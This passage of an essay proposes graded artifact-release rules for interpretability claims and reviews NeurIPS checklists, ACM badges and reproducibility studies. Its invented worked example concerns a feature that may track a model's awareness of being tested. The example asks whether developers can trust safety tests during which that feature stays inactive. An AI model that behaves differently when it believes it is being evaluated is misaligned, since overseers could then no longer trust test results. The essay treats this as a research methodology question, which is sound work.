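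Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against the three criteria, and none meets them all. They judge that probing is reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable and predictive, that sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, and that attention maps fail all three. A venue that required all three would have to reject most of the field's work. A release rule is less demanding because it requires only that others be able to check whether a claim meets the criteria.

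### A schedule of releases

The schedule below combines these proposals with the tests needed for features and circuits. It is not a published standard, and nobody appears to have tried it. Each row adds to the requirements of the rows above it, but authors release only the kinds of artifact they used, so those who trained no dictionary for a circuit paper have none to release. If the model is public, they can name the exact version instead of releasing the weights.

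| Claim | Minimum release | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory observation ("we noticed that…") | Model version and layer; how the authors chose their examples | The venue labels the observation unchecked |
| Causal effect ("changing X changes Y") | Intervention code and settings; prompts; random seeds; raw outputs | The venue labels the effect unchecked |
| Named concept ("X represents Y") | Dictionary or probe, with a description of its training data; labelling procedure; results on a random sample, including failures | The authors reword the claim to describe the inputs they tested |
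| Complete circuit ("this is the mechanism") | Connections and token positions; ablation code and reference data; a score for each prompt; every subset tested, with the search code | The authors claim only that the components contribute |
| Claim used to justify a safety decision | Data typical of real use; thresholds fixed in advance; the result that would have reversed the decision | The venue or decision-maker refuses the claim as grounds for the decision |

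The consequences differ because the gaps between claim and release differ. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) lists four remedies for a claim that exceeds its evidence: collect more evidence, weaken the claim, narrow its scope, or change its status, for instance by presenting a finding as a hypothesis. Li discusses evidence in AI-assisted research generally, not artifact release, but the remedies carry over fairly well. If authors ran an intervention and cannot share the code, rewording the result as a correlation would misdescribe what they did, so a label is more accurate. If they say that a feature represents deception but share only passages about lying, they can weaken the claim to fit those passages.

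The rule reserves refusal for safety decisions because other people bear the consequences of a mistake. The requirement to name a result that would have reversed the decision has a precedent in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting how developers test AI models for chemical and biological dangers. At minimum, STREAM requires a developer to say what results could have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also say whether it registered beforehand how it would interpret the results, publicly or with a credible third party. Registering this beforehand matters because a developer that decides what a feature's activity means only after seeing the data can justify almost any decision.

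### One invented paper under the rule

Suppose a paper describes a feature in an open model that seems to track whether the model thinks someone is testing it. The authors print 20 prompts from safety tests, 19 of which activate the feature. Setting the feature to zero reduces the share of answers that mention a test from 30% to 6%. The authors then name the concept, describe a circuit of nine attention heads that activates the feature, and recommend that developers use the feature to tell which safety tests to trust.

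The authors first list their main claims in the strongest wording used anywhere in the paper and declare a grade for each. They upload the dictionary and a description of its training data, the labelling procedure, the prompts, the code for switching off the feature and single heads, the random seeds and all the outputs. They have not run the feature on ordinary text, and they did not record which combinations of heads they removed.

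The venue then compares the upload with the schedule. At this stage it checks only whether someone else could test the claims, not whether they are true. In Lan and colleagues' example of an audit, the model version, code, seeds and evaluation data are also collected before anyone tries to repeat the result. The venue reports two gaps in the release and one problem with the recommendation to developers.

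To fill the first gap, the authors run the feature on 2,000 ordinary prompts. It is active on 120 of them, mostly school quizzes and exam questions. They could defend the original label but decide a narrower one fits better. They cannot reconstruct the search over combinations of heads before the deadline, so they drop the claim that the circuit is complete. They also cannot support the recommendation to developers. To show that an inactive feature means an unaware model, they would need cases of awareness identified without the feature, and they have none.

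| Sentence submitted | Grade | Missing | Sentence published |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The feature is active on prompts from safety tests." | Exploratory observation | Nothing | Unchanged |
| "Switching it off makes the model mention tests less often." | Causal effect | Nothing | Unchanged |
| "The feature represents awareness of being tested." | Named concept | Results on ordinary text | "The feature responds to text that resembles a test or an exam." |
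| "Nine heads form the complete circuit that activates it." | Complete circuit | Subsets tested and search code | "Nine heads contribute to activating it." |
| "Developers can trust any test during which it stays inactive." | Safety decision | Independently identified cases of awareness | Removed |

The published paper could still be wrong. A reader might delete words such as "exam" and "evaluate" from the released prompts and find that the feature is no longer active, which would mean that it responds to a handful of words. The rule would have let a reader find this error in an afternoon, though it would not have prevented it.

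### Escaping by softer wording

Authors could avoid most of the schedule by choosing weaker verbs. Lin and Liu accept that papers can avoid their protocol's requirements in this way, by framing claims descriptively. This is sometimes a good outcome, as in the invented paper, where the weaker wording was more accurate. It is a problem when readers still draw the stronger conclusion.

Some medical journals have long restricted causal claims according to study design. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, a review of studies of risk factors, notes that *JAMA* allows causal language only for randomised trials and that the *New England Journal of Medicine* does not allow it in observational studies. Of the 66 articles in the review, 59 used the term "risk factor", which avoids the word "cause". Some of them discussed the risk factors as targets for intervention, which makes sense only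 if the factors are causes.

*Hedges, mottes, and baileys* (Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues, 2023) tested how a study's wording affects readers' judgement of it. The 142 participants, mostly psychology researchers, read two abstracts of invented non-experimental studies, one in causal language and one in vaguer statistical language such as "predicts". They rated the vaguely worded studies as better designed and analysed, by 0.34 to 0.80 standard deviations, and thought these studies supported the policy recommendations at least as well as the causally worded ones.

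Many participants may have missed the difference the experiment was testing, which is a serious weakness. When asked how many of the two abstracts used explicitly causal language, 79 of the 142 did not answer correctly, and 53 of those thought that both did. This is also a problem for a rule based on wording, because it suggests that trained readers often don't notice whether a sentence is causal.

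A venue can close part of the loophole by grading what a paper recommends as well as what it asserts. Number the rows of the schedule from 1 to 5, and let

required grade = max(grade of the wording, grade of the use),

where the grade of the use is the weakest claim that would have to be true for the recommendation to make sense. A paper might say only that a feature "is associated with" deceptive answers, which is grade 1, and then advise developers to suppress it. Suppressing it would be pointless unless the feature affected the answers, so the use is at least grade 2 and the authors would have to release their intervention code. If they had never run an intervention, they would have to drop the advice.

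Hedging with "may" would not exempt authors from the release requirement either if the venue followed Joshi and colleagues' codebook, which disregards such hedges. Authors who soften every sentence and recommend nothing could still avoid the requirement. The venue could therefore use another of Li's ideas and have each paper state the next stronger claim that its evidence does not support. "We have not shown that this feature affects the model's answers" is harder to misread than "is associated with".

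### When a modest claim has large consequences

The strength of a claim's wording can differ from its importance. The full account of a small network that does modular addition is about as strong as an interpretability claim can be, but no safety decision depends on it. The schedule would require a complete release, which is little work for a one-layer model. It is more worrying when an important claim is worded cautiously, because a cautious observation in one document can become the basis for a decision in another.

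Clinical guidelines show how this happens. Wang, Wei and Labrecque (2026), in *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies*, compared 300 statements from diabetes guidelines with the studies they cited. Of the 114 causal statements, 31 (27%) were stronger than anything in their sources. Of 83 recommendations, 29 (35%) depended on a stronger causal claim than any of their supporting statements. For example, one guideline recommended a style of interviewing to change patients' behaviour, but the strongest supporting statement in the sample was only that fear of illness is part of patients' motivation. Wang, Wei and Labrecque add that several weak studies can together justify a stronger claim, so some of these jumps may be reasonable.

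Interpretability has a similar chain. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of informal research notes, mentions that the company used sparse-autoencoder features in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. A system card reports a developer's tests of a new model, and readers may use it to judge whether the release was safe. Results from a method discussed in informal notes can therefore also appear in a formal safety document.

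The schedule's last row therefore applies to whoever uses the claim. A researcher who posts a tentative observation should not have to assemble a full release because a company later relies on it. The company would have to obtain the materials, rerun the work itself or leave the claim out of its argument. This avoids punishing researchers for publishing early.

### Rigour against speed

Exploratory work depends on trying many ideas and dropping most of them, and documenting each one leaves less time to try others. Anthropic's interpretability team deals with this by labelling its updates as preliminary. In both the July 2024 and the June 2026 editions, the team asks readers to treat the contents like preliminary results shared by a colleague "at a lab meeting, rather than a mature paper". The team has kept this wording for two years, which suggests it finds the category useful.

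Such posts can already meet the schedule's light requirements for an exploratory observation. One item in the June 2026 edition describes sparse autoencoders that read the average activation over a whole conversation turn instead of one token at a time. The post names the model (Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct), the layer, the training conversations and the language model that judged the results. It also reports a test on which the new method did worse. The judge had to pick out one turn from ten using only its features, and it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged version and 95% with the ordinary one.

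Quick posts can also correct papers that took longer to prepare. Templeton and colleagues had reported how often a feature's label fitted the text on which the feature was active. Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), members of the team asked the reverse question of how often a feature is active when its concept is present. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet search 160,000 snippets of text for each of four concepts. The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely to test. The features for the other three concepts did not match their labels perfectly, and the team saw some evidence that several features together covered each broad topic. If the team had needed to prepare a full release first, this correction might have come later or not at all.

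But working quickly can make more work later for the same researchers. The same edition describes an attempt to reproduce a key result from one of the team's early papers, a set of tables showing which words a one-layer model links together. The result proved "quite fiddly to reproduce" because it was sensitive to subtle details of training. In the best runs, about 25% to 75% of the entries could be interpreted. The team advises suspicion when fewer than about 10% can, since the reader may be seeing patterns that aren't there. A complete record of the original training would probably have saved the team some work.

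A result's label does not carry over when the result is cited, so a later paper can cite a lab-meeting note in the same way as a finished study. A venue could require authors to repeat the label when their argument depends on an unchecked result, which would add one word per citation.

Nobody appears to have measured how much time releasing artifacts adds to an interpretability project. It probably adds little when researchers keep their code and outputs in order from the start, and a lot when they have to reconstruct months of work before a deadline. This is a reason to tell authors about the schedule when they begin a project rather than at submission.

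### Whether standards are premature

*Reflections on Qualitative Research*, by Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic, makes the best case for caution about standards. It argues that interpretability has no established paradigm and that even the idea of a feature is open to dispute. Olah and Jermyn think researchers in such a field can easily define a metric and measure it carefully without ever establishing that it tracks the property they are interested in. They call this a kind of "Cargo-Cult Science", after Richard Feynman's term for work that imitates the form of science without its substance. In an example from their own team, summary statistics made a new way of training dictionaries look promising until someone looked at the features and saw that the statistics were misleading.

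Olah and Jermyn also defend observations that come without statistics. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope, the structure was too intricate to be noise or a flaw in the lens, and it would have been a discovery even if he had looked at hundreds of dull samples first. This is a good defence of claims that a pattern exists, but it does not extend to claims about how often the pattern occurs or what it means. They also warn that qualitative researchers can very easily fool themselves.

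Their argument counts against a rule that fixes which metrics a paper must report, but much less against a rule that requires release. If summary statistics hide what matters, outsiders have more need of the underlying features and examples, because they may notice something that the reported number concealed. Released materials also remain useful after a metric goes out of fashion, since others can apply the next one to them.

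*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a preregistered study of circuits, found that defensible changes to the analysis altered the conclusions at a rate of 0.73. The choice of metric mattered most, yet fixing it removed only 0.14 of that rate, so a venue that standardised the metric would leave most of the problem in place. Requiring authors to release their settings and code would let others vary all the choices and measure the effect, which the study says takes little compute compared with searching for the circuit.

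Defenders of early standards mostly promise to keep them modest. Lin and Liu reply that their protocol imposes no particular framework and requires only assumptions that authors' experiments already depend on. Lan and colleagues expect early drafts to be imperfect but to show where researchers disagree. It may be easier to begin with one kind of claim. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) does this for the claim that a model's explanation of its answer draws on the cue that led to the answer. Before presenting results, it states what would support or refute the claim. It also separates the claim from weaker ones, such as the claim that the cue can be read from the activations, which may be true simply because the cue's words are in the prompt.

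This objection also applies to the schedule, because two of its rows rely on the ideas of a named concept and a complete circuit. If the field abandons either idea, those rows will have to change. Authors may also fill in forms without thinking. Lin and Liu foresee boilerplate sections on assumptions and want reviewers to distinguish them from substantive ones. Files are somewhat harder to fake than paragraphs, since code either runs or fails, but authors can still satisfy the rule by uploading a folder that is too disorganised to use.

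### The burden on small groups

Most of the work in preparing a release is cleaning code, writing instructions and answering questions from people who cannot get it to run. A large laboratory can assign an engineer to this, while a doctoral student has to do it alone. Storage is rarely a problem. A dictionary of 500 million numbers takes up about one gigabyte at two bytes each, and sites that host models will store a file of that size for free.

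*Explanation Multiplicity* comes with a release that links each reported number to a configuration file, a random seed and a record of the software environment. The final analysis runs on an ordinary laptop, and a script checks the numbers in the manuscript against the stored results. The repository also contains 343 automated tests. A release this thorough takes work, and a venue that made it the minimum would exclude many small groups, so the schedule requires working materials, not polished software.

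Grading helps small groups to some extent, because a modest paper needs only a modest release. But it also unfairly favors groups with more staff, who could more easily prepare the release that a strong claim requires. A student who had found a complete circuit might have to call it partial because they lacked time to package the evidence. Venues could reduce this problem by accepting the remaining files some months after publication, with an "unchecked" label until they arrive, and by supplying templates like those Lin and Liu provide for their protocol.

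A common rule may still be better for small groups than the present system of mostly voluntary release. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026), which asks authors to match claims about benchmark rankings to the strength of their evidence, notes that individual papers are unlikely to change community-wide practices. Authors who voluntarily release everything take on extra work and expose their mistakes, while their competitors can avoid both. If every author of a strong claim had to release the same materials, careful groups would no longer be at a disadvantage. Small groups also gain more than large ones from other people's releases, because they are less able to train a large dictionary or repeat an expensive search themselves.

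## Checklists and artifact badges at computing conferences

Computing conferences have mainly tried checklists and badges to get authors to release code and data. Authors use a checklist to declare what they have released and explain why they withheld anything. Conferences award badges to papers whose artifacts pass inspection by other researchers. A venue could use either to require more release for stronger claims, so it matters how much they have changed what authors release and which faults they catch.

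### The NeurIPS programme of 2019

NeurIPS started a reproducibility programme in 2019. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, describe its three parts:

- a policy under which the conference expected, but did not require, code for accepted papers that present experiments with a new algorithm;
- a checklist that authors had to complete at submission and again for the final version;
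- a challenge in which volunteers, many of them students on machine-learning courses, tried to reproduce accepted papers.

The checklist drew on one that *Nature* uses for the life sciences. Pineau and colleagues trace the general idea to the pre-flight checks Boeing introduced in 1935 after a prototype crashed. Pilots go through their list before takeoff, but many authors probably see theirs only after finishing their experiments, when it can improve their reporting more easily than the experiments themselves.

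Code release rose sharply. The table compares the programme's first year with the previous one and with ICML, another large machine-learning conference.

| Conference | Policy on code | Papers with code at submission | Accepted papers with code in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may submit it | Not reported | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Strongly encouraged; availability counts in decisions | 36% | 67% |
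| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected but not required | 40% | 74.4% |

It is hard to say which part of the programme caused the rise, or whether any did, because the three parts arrived almost together and no comparison group of authors went without them. ICML reached 67% in the same year with a different policy, so code sharing may have been increasing anyway. The figures count papers that link to code, while Hicsonmez and colleagues' lower counts for recent years exclude links that lead nowhere, so the two are hard to compare. Pineau and colleagues also leave open the question of the linked code's long-term value.

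Authors from industry often left code out of their initial submissions, but most reported having supplied it by the deadline for final versions. Companies had been expected to resist because their code may contain trade secrets or depend on private libraries, so these reports are mildly encouraging for interpretability, where companies produce some of the most prominent results. However, code is much less sensitive than a commercial model's weights.

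In the survey at the end of the review period, reviewers reported 5,298 cases in which authors had provided code. They looked at it in 2,255 of these (43%) and found it useful for the review in 1,315 (25%). In another 3,881 cases, the authors had provided no code and the reviewer wished they had.

Reviewers were less positive about the checklist itself, and 34% called the answers useful for evaluating a submission. For 87% of submissions, submitters said that they had clearly defined their measures or statistics, yet for 36% they considered error bars not applicable, which is odd because only 9% of submissions were primarily theoretical. Pineau and colleagues conclude that they have no firm evidence the programme improved the quality of papers, and they list the accuracy of authors' answers among the questions that still need study.

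The challenge was the only part of the program in which outsiders tested results. Volunteers signed up to reproduce 173 papers, about 12% of those accepted, and 84 of their reports went through review. Pineau and colleagues declined to turn the reports into a reproducibility score because most of the findings were too nuanced. For example, a paper's results might reproduce on one dataset but not on another.

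### What the main venues require now

NeurIPS 2026 desk-rejects submissions that omit the checklist, meaning it turns them down without review. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" to each question and justify each answer in one or two sentences. Reviewers see the answers, and the conference publishes them with accepted papers. However, a "no" is generally not grounds for rejection, so most of the practices on the checklist are optional.

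The form treats reproducibility and code release separately. Authors have to offer "some reasonable avenue" for reproducibility, which may be released code, detailed instructions, a downloadable model or access to a hosted one. Access to a closed model may be limited, for example to registered users, but other researchers should still have some way to reproduce or verify the results. NeurIPS encourages authors to release code but does not let reviewers reject a paper simply for not including it, unless the code is central to the contribution, as it is for a new open-source benchmark. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) includes a completed 2025 form with the same rule.

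Other large venues are similar or more relaxed.

| Venue | What authors fill in about reproducibility | Position on code |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Compulsory checklist | Encouraged |
| ICML 2026 | No separate form in the author instructions | Encouraged; availability counts in decisions |
| ICLR 2027 | Optional statement of one paragraph | Encouraged |
| AISTATS 2026 | Compulsory checklist | Authors may supply a public link |
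| Conferences using ACL Rolling Review | Responsible NLP checklist | A "no" was not grounds for rejection in the 2024 form |

Of these conferences, ICML offers the strongest incentive to release code, because reviewers may count it in a paper's favour. ICLR requires a statement on the use of AI tools but only recommends one on reproducibility. The reproducibility statement should tell readers where to find the details needed to repeat the work rather than include them. AISTATS, a smaller conference on machine learning and statistics, places its checklist after the references.

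None of the three largest conferences requires reviewers to open the files. NeurIPS (2026) tells them they don't have to read supplementary material, ICML leaves it up to them, and ICLR encourages them to look. A reviewer with six papers and a few weeks may reasonably decide not to. A paper could therefore be accepted without anyone noticing that its author uploaded the wrong folder.

File size is a particular problem for dictionaries. NeurIPS accepts supplementary files of up to 100 megabytes. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders on ten language models, giving each dictionary four times as many features as the model has activations at the chosen layer. For GPT-2, the encoder and decoder weights come to about 4.7 million numbers, or 19 megabytes at four bytes each. For Llama 3.1 70B, they come to 537 million numbers, or more than two gigabytes. Researchers who wanted reviewers to see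 the larger dictionary would have to host it elsewhere, under a link that doesn't reveal who they are.

### What the language-processing checklist changed

Conferences on natural language processing (NLP) adopted a reproducibility checklist in 2020. NAACL's 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist* lists items such as the computing infrastructure, the running time, the number of parameters and a link to source code, which the organisers recommended for final versions. ACL's *Reproducibility FAQs* warns that a paper could cover every item and still not be reproducible, because research in the field is so varied.

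*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 anonymous responses to this checklist. After its introduction, papers more often reported efficiency, performance on validation data, summary statistics and hyperparameters (settings researchers choose before training). This is better evidence than NeurIPS had in 2019 that a checklist can change what authors report, though other changes in the field over the same period could have contributed.

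Authors said they would release code for only 46% of submissions. Reviewers rated the reproducibility of those submissions 8% higher on average, a bigger difference than for any other checklist item. But these ratings were only impressions, which reviewers could give without rerunning the experiments.

Magnusson, Smith and Dodge also found that submissions with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, perhaps because careful authors write better papers. Authors who believe that "yes" helps their chances still have a reason to give that answer too generously. They would have more reason if their answers determined how much they had to release, especially if nobody compared the answers with the released files.

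The present checklist, which ACL Rolling Review runs for the main NLP conferences, combines the reproducibility items with items on ethics and data use. NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* made completing the checklist a condition of appearing at the 2022 conference. The 2024 version of ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research Checklist* required authors to identify the section of the paper that supported a "yes" answer and to give a reason for a "no".

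The organisers have since made false answers riskier. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), incorrect or misleading answers can lead to desk rejection, and accepted papers now include their completed checklists as appendices. Readers who cannot find the promised code can therefore point to the authors' statement that it exists. Publication probably deters careless answers more than confidential review does, because readers have years to notice a discrepancy, compared with weeks for reviewers. The checks still depend on someone choosing to look, and they cover less when the form is shorter, as at the 2026 ACL conference, which used only a subset of ACL Rolling Review's questions.

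### Whether shared code leads to reproduced results

Requiring release makes sense only if it helps others check results. The best-known figures come from Gundersen and colleagues' replication study, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, cited earlier for its reproduction rates of 86% with code and data and 33% with data alone. The team began with 30 highly cited AI papers and dropped eight that needed data or hardware they could not practically obtain. Of the remaining 22, they reproduced six fully and five partly.

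Those rates are consistent with 6 successes out of 7 papers with code and data, and 5 out of 15 with data alone. If sharing code had no effect, groups this small would still show a difference at least this large about 6% of the time. The rates also count partial reproductions as successes. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that sharing code helps, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

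Gundersen and colleagues also found that the quality of the code's documentation made no apparent difference. Even incomplete or poorly documented code helped, whereas poor documentation of the data was associated with failure to reproduce the results. If this holds for interpretability, a venue should accept untidy scripts but be strict about prompts, reference data and the rule for selecting examples. But twenty-two papers are too few to settle this, and they may not have involved anything like a dictionary or an ablation.

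Released code is also useful when the authors are unavailable. In Edward Raff's reimplementation study, the success rate was 85% with the authors' help but, as Pineau and colleagues report, only 4% when they did not reply. Authors who knew their results were sound may have been more willing to reply, in which case the gap exaggerates the value of their help. Still, students graduate and researchers change jobs, and archived code remains available when they do.

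Available code does not always run. Collberg and Proebsting (2016), in *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research*, looked for the software behind 402 papers on computer systems. They obtained and built it within half an hour for about 32% of the papers, and with more effort for about 48%. They did not check whether the software produced the published results.

### How ACM badges work

Inspecting artifacts takes more work than reading a form. Database researchers began inspecting them at the SIGMOD conference in 2008, and Pineau and colleagues cite advice from that experience to inspect artifacts only for accepted papers, which are likely to have more impact. Programming-language and software-engineering conferences later set up committees to inspect artifacts. The current version of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) policy *Artifact Review and Badging*, which dates from 2020,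 defines five badges.

| Badge | What a paper needs to earn it |
|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The authors have placed artifacts in a public archive that gives them a permanent identifier |
| Artifacts Evaluated: Functional | Evaluators find the artifacts documented, relevant to the main results, as complete as possible and able to run |
| Artifacts Evaluated: Reusable | The artifacts are also well enough organised and documented for others to build on |
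| Results Reproduced | Another team obtains the main results, using the authors' artifacts at least in part |
| Results Replicated | Another team obtains the main results without the authors' artifacts |

Availability and evaluation are badged separately. An artifact can be badged as available without anyone having run it. It can also earn either of the "Evaluated" badges without being public, as long as the evaluators have access. A paper could therefore show that a competent outsider had examined a private dictionary, though other readers would have to trust the outsider's assessment.

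ACM swapped the meanings of its "replicated" and "reproduced" badges in 2020. Before then, "replicated" meant that another team had confirmed the results using the paper's artifacts, and "reproduced" meant that it had done so without them. A 2018 paper with a "Results Replicated" badge may therefore have passed the easier of the two tests.

Each conference decides which badges to offer. Usually a separate committee, mostly doctoral students and other early-career researchers, examines the artifacts after the conference accepts the paper. Participation is voluntary, and if the artifacts fail, the paper is still published but without the badge. ICSE, a leading software-engineering conference, requires authors to include a data availability section, but under its *Open Science Policies*, papers receive the same review whether or not they disclose anything.

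Keeping the two decisions separate lets evaluators ask authors to fix a broken installation script without reopening the question of acceptance, and it gives authors little reason to hide problems. But authors with the weakest artifacts are the least likely to apply. A missing badge could mean that the artifacts failed, that the authors had no time to apply or that they never considered it.

The author instructions of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR do not provide for this kind of inspection. The nearest equivalent is the reproducibility challenge, which began with papers submitted to ICLR 2018 and became an official NeurIPS track in 2026. Under NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, outsiders may submit confirmations, partial replications and failed replications of papers that appeared at major venues from 2025 onwards. These studies produce the kind of evidence that a "Results Reproduced"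 badge represents. But volunteers choose the papers, the original paper receives no badge, and sharing code is only "strongly recommended" even for the reproduction studies.

### Whether badged artifacts work and whether badges change behaviour

The most relevant study is *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski et al., 2023), because it concerns machine-learning code. It examined nearly 750 papers on the security of machine learning from leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022, a period when some of these conferences introduced artifact evaluation. It found no statistically significant difference in artifact availability before and after the change. In the three years for which it had results, however, artifacts that had passed evaluation worked more often than those that had not gone through it.

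Evaluation may have improved the artifacts, since a committee that cannot install a program will tell the authors what is wrong. It may also have attracted authors whose code already worked. The study cannot separate these explanations, but in either case a badge gives readers some indication that the code will run. Voluntary evaluation seems to have done little to get more authors at these conferences to release anything.

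A badge also describes an artifact as it was when someone tested it. Software libraries change, links break and hosting services close, but conferences do not normally repeat the inspection. Interpretability code is vulnerable to library updates because it accesses a model's internal components by name, and an update can change those names. Files in a public archive remain available but can still stop working.

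The benefits to authors may be small. *A Retrospective Study of One Decade of Artifact Evaluations* (Winter et al., 2022) found that software engineering and programming languages papers with artifacts did not generally get more attention. Authors who want visibility therefore have little reason to spend a week preparing files for a committee.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (Kidwell et al., 2016) examined the journal *Psychological Science*, which began offering badges for open data in 2014. The share of its articles reporting open data rose from under 3% to 39% by the first half of 2015, while the share at comparable journals changed little. But the journal introduced other reforms at the same time, and researchers who already favoured sharing may have started sending it their work.

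Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett (2020) avoided these problems with a randomised trial, *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?* They offered a badge for sharing data on 80 articles and made no offer on another 80. Each group shared two datasets. With so few, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction, but it does show that offering a badge was not enough to make sharing common among these medical researchers.

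### One dictionary paper under both schemes

Delisle and Tan completed the NeurIPS checklist for their paper on sparse autoencoders and released a great deal, so the paper is a good test of what either scheme would catch. They ranked the features in each dictionary by how much the model's predictions worsened when a feature was removed, then retrained the dictionary from a different random starting point. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in the second dictionary.

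Delisle and Tan answered "yes" to the question about open data and code, and named both the code and the trained dictionaries. They answered "no" on computing resources because they had listed the hardware but only some running times, and "no" on licences because they had not yet set them out in full. NeurIPS hopes to encourage such frank answers by not penalising them.

If they had withheld the dictionaries, they could still have answered "yes" by pointing to the code, or "no" with a sentence of explanation. Another question covers the documentation of new assets, and the correct answer for a paper that releases none is "N/A". At best, the form would have recorded the omission where a reader might overlook it.

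Another paper's form contains an ambiguous "yes". For *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, the researchers answered "yes" on open data and code, explaining that all the data and models they used were public. Elsewhere in the form, they wrote that they had released code, the recipe for training the models and documentation on how to use them. They may well have released the trained dictionaries too, but these answers leave that unclear, and a question that named the dictionary would have settled it.

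An evaluator awarding the "Functional" badge would be more likely to notice a missing dictionary, because the scripts would fail to load it. But if the code trained a new dictionary instead, everything would run and the package could look complete. For GPT-2, the evaluator would have a dictionary without most of the features the paper identified as important, and no way to examine the originals. ACM also lets authors leave out proprietary components if they document them, so a company could earn the badge with a substitute.

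Errors in an ablation can be hard to catch with checklists and badges. For example, a paper might describe replacing a feature's activation with its average, while the code sets it to zero. The authors, unaware of the mistake, would truthfully report on the checklist that they had described their experiments. Evaluators would find that the code runs. A team using the same code would get the same numbers and could award "Results Reproduced". Finding the mismatch would require reading the code closely or writing a new version from the paper's description.

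Delisle and Tan disclose an error that merely rerunning their original code would have reproduced exactly. The code counted how often features were active across 106,496 activations but divided by 100,000, so every rate was about 6.5% too high. They corrected the affected averages and explained how the error changed their cut-off for including features.

An ablation can also mislead even when it matches its description. When Delisle and Tan replaced each feature's activation at every word with a random draw from that feature's own values, only 4% of the top 50 features in GPT-2 had a match in another dictionary. When they changed the activation only where the feature was active, and drew only from its non-zero values, 83% did. A paper could therefore report that the important features are stable or unstable depending on which test it used, and it would deserve "yes" answers and a working-code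 badge either way.

The table sets out what each scheme would probably catch, judging from its rules. Nobody appears to have tried this on real interpretability papers.

| Fault | NeurIPS checklist | Functional badge | Results Reproduced | Results Replicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authors withheld the dictionary | Only if they say so | Probably, unless the code trains a new one | Yes, if the claim concerns particular features | No, because the second team builds its own |
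| The code performs a different ablation from the one in the paper | No | Only if an evaluator reads the code | No | Probably |
| The ablation matches the paper but the conclusion depends on it | No | No | No | Only if the second team chooses another ablation |

The most demanding badge is therefore not always the most useful. For a claim about a single feature, a "Functional" badge that required the original dictionary would help more than a replication with a new dictionary.

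Conferences wrote their checklist questions for researchers who train a model and measure its performance. Trott, who studied how attention to the previous word develops during the training of small language models, answered "N/A" to the question about experimental settings because he had trained nothing himself. His paper did describe settings, such as which sentences he used and how he averaged the attention scores. The form has no questions about what replaced an ablated activation, how many features the researchers searched or how often a feature was active when it should not have been. If conferences added these three questions for interpretability papers, authors could answer them in a few minutes, and reviewers would know which files to open.

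### Where the strength of a claim comes in

Requirements at these venues vary with the kind of contribution. At NeurIPS, authors who present a new algorithm should explain how to reproduce it, and those who present a new model should give others a way to use or rebuild it. IJCAI, a general AI conference, also recognises that proofs, algorithms and data call for different resources. Circuits and labelled features do not fit NeurIPS's examples well, and the conference has no separate level of requirement for a paper that claims to have found the whole mechanism.

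NeurIPS reviewers also apply their criteria differently to five types of paper, including theory and negative results. One type, "Concept & Feasibility", is for ambitious ideas that one paper cannot fully validate. Reviewers should demand more originality and significance from these papers, as well as strong support for their claims, but this higher standard does not require authors to release anything extra.

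ACM's badges are just as uniform. Evaluators apply the same definition of "functional" to a paper that reports a correlation and to one that announces a complete circuit. Claims matter more for "Results Reproduced" and "Results Replicated", because ACM allows small differences in the numbers as long as they would not change the paper's main claims. If a second team finds that a circuit recovers 70% of a behaviour instead of 87%, the claim that its heads contribute still holds, but the stronger claim that they are the mechanism becomes doubtful. Even so, researchers who make the stronger claim have no greater duty to seek a badge.

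Trott measured where attention heads attend and stated that this was not enough to establish what the heads do. He still released his code and data. If he had claimed to have found the mechanism, NeurIPS would have given him the same checklist and accepted the same answers.

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that reviews papers throughout the year, comes closest to making authors' obligations depend on what they claim. Its reviewers judge whether accurate, convincing and clear evidence supports the claims, and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. Acceptance does not require importance or novelty. When a claim goes beyond its evidence, the authors can add evidence or scale back the claim. The same options apply to an overstated claim about a feature under the release schedule.

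The NeurIPS checklist begins with a similar question, where authors confirm that their main claims match their results. Reviewers also consider whether the claims have enough support, but they weigh this alongside significance and originality, so a cautious rewording may make a paper look less exciting. TMLR does not ask authors to show that their result is important, so they lose less by replacing "the circuit" with "nine heads that contribute".

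TMLR's test concerns evidence, not artifact release. Some reviewers could decide that a claim about a deception feature isn't believable without testing the dictionary, and ask for the dictionary. Others could find the printed examples convincing and accept the paper. Reviewers often disagree in this way. In a 2014 NeurIPS experiment that Pineau and colleagues describe, two groups of reviewers independently judged the same tenth of the submissions and disagreed on 57% of the papers accepted. To turn its test into a release rule, TMLR would have to specify which materials each kind of claim needs, so that the requirement did not depend on which reviewers a paper got.

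## Data-deposition rules in biology

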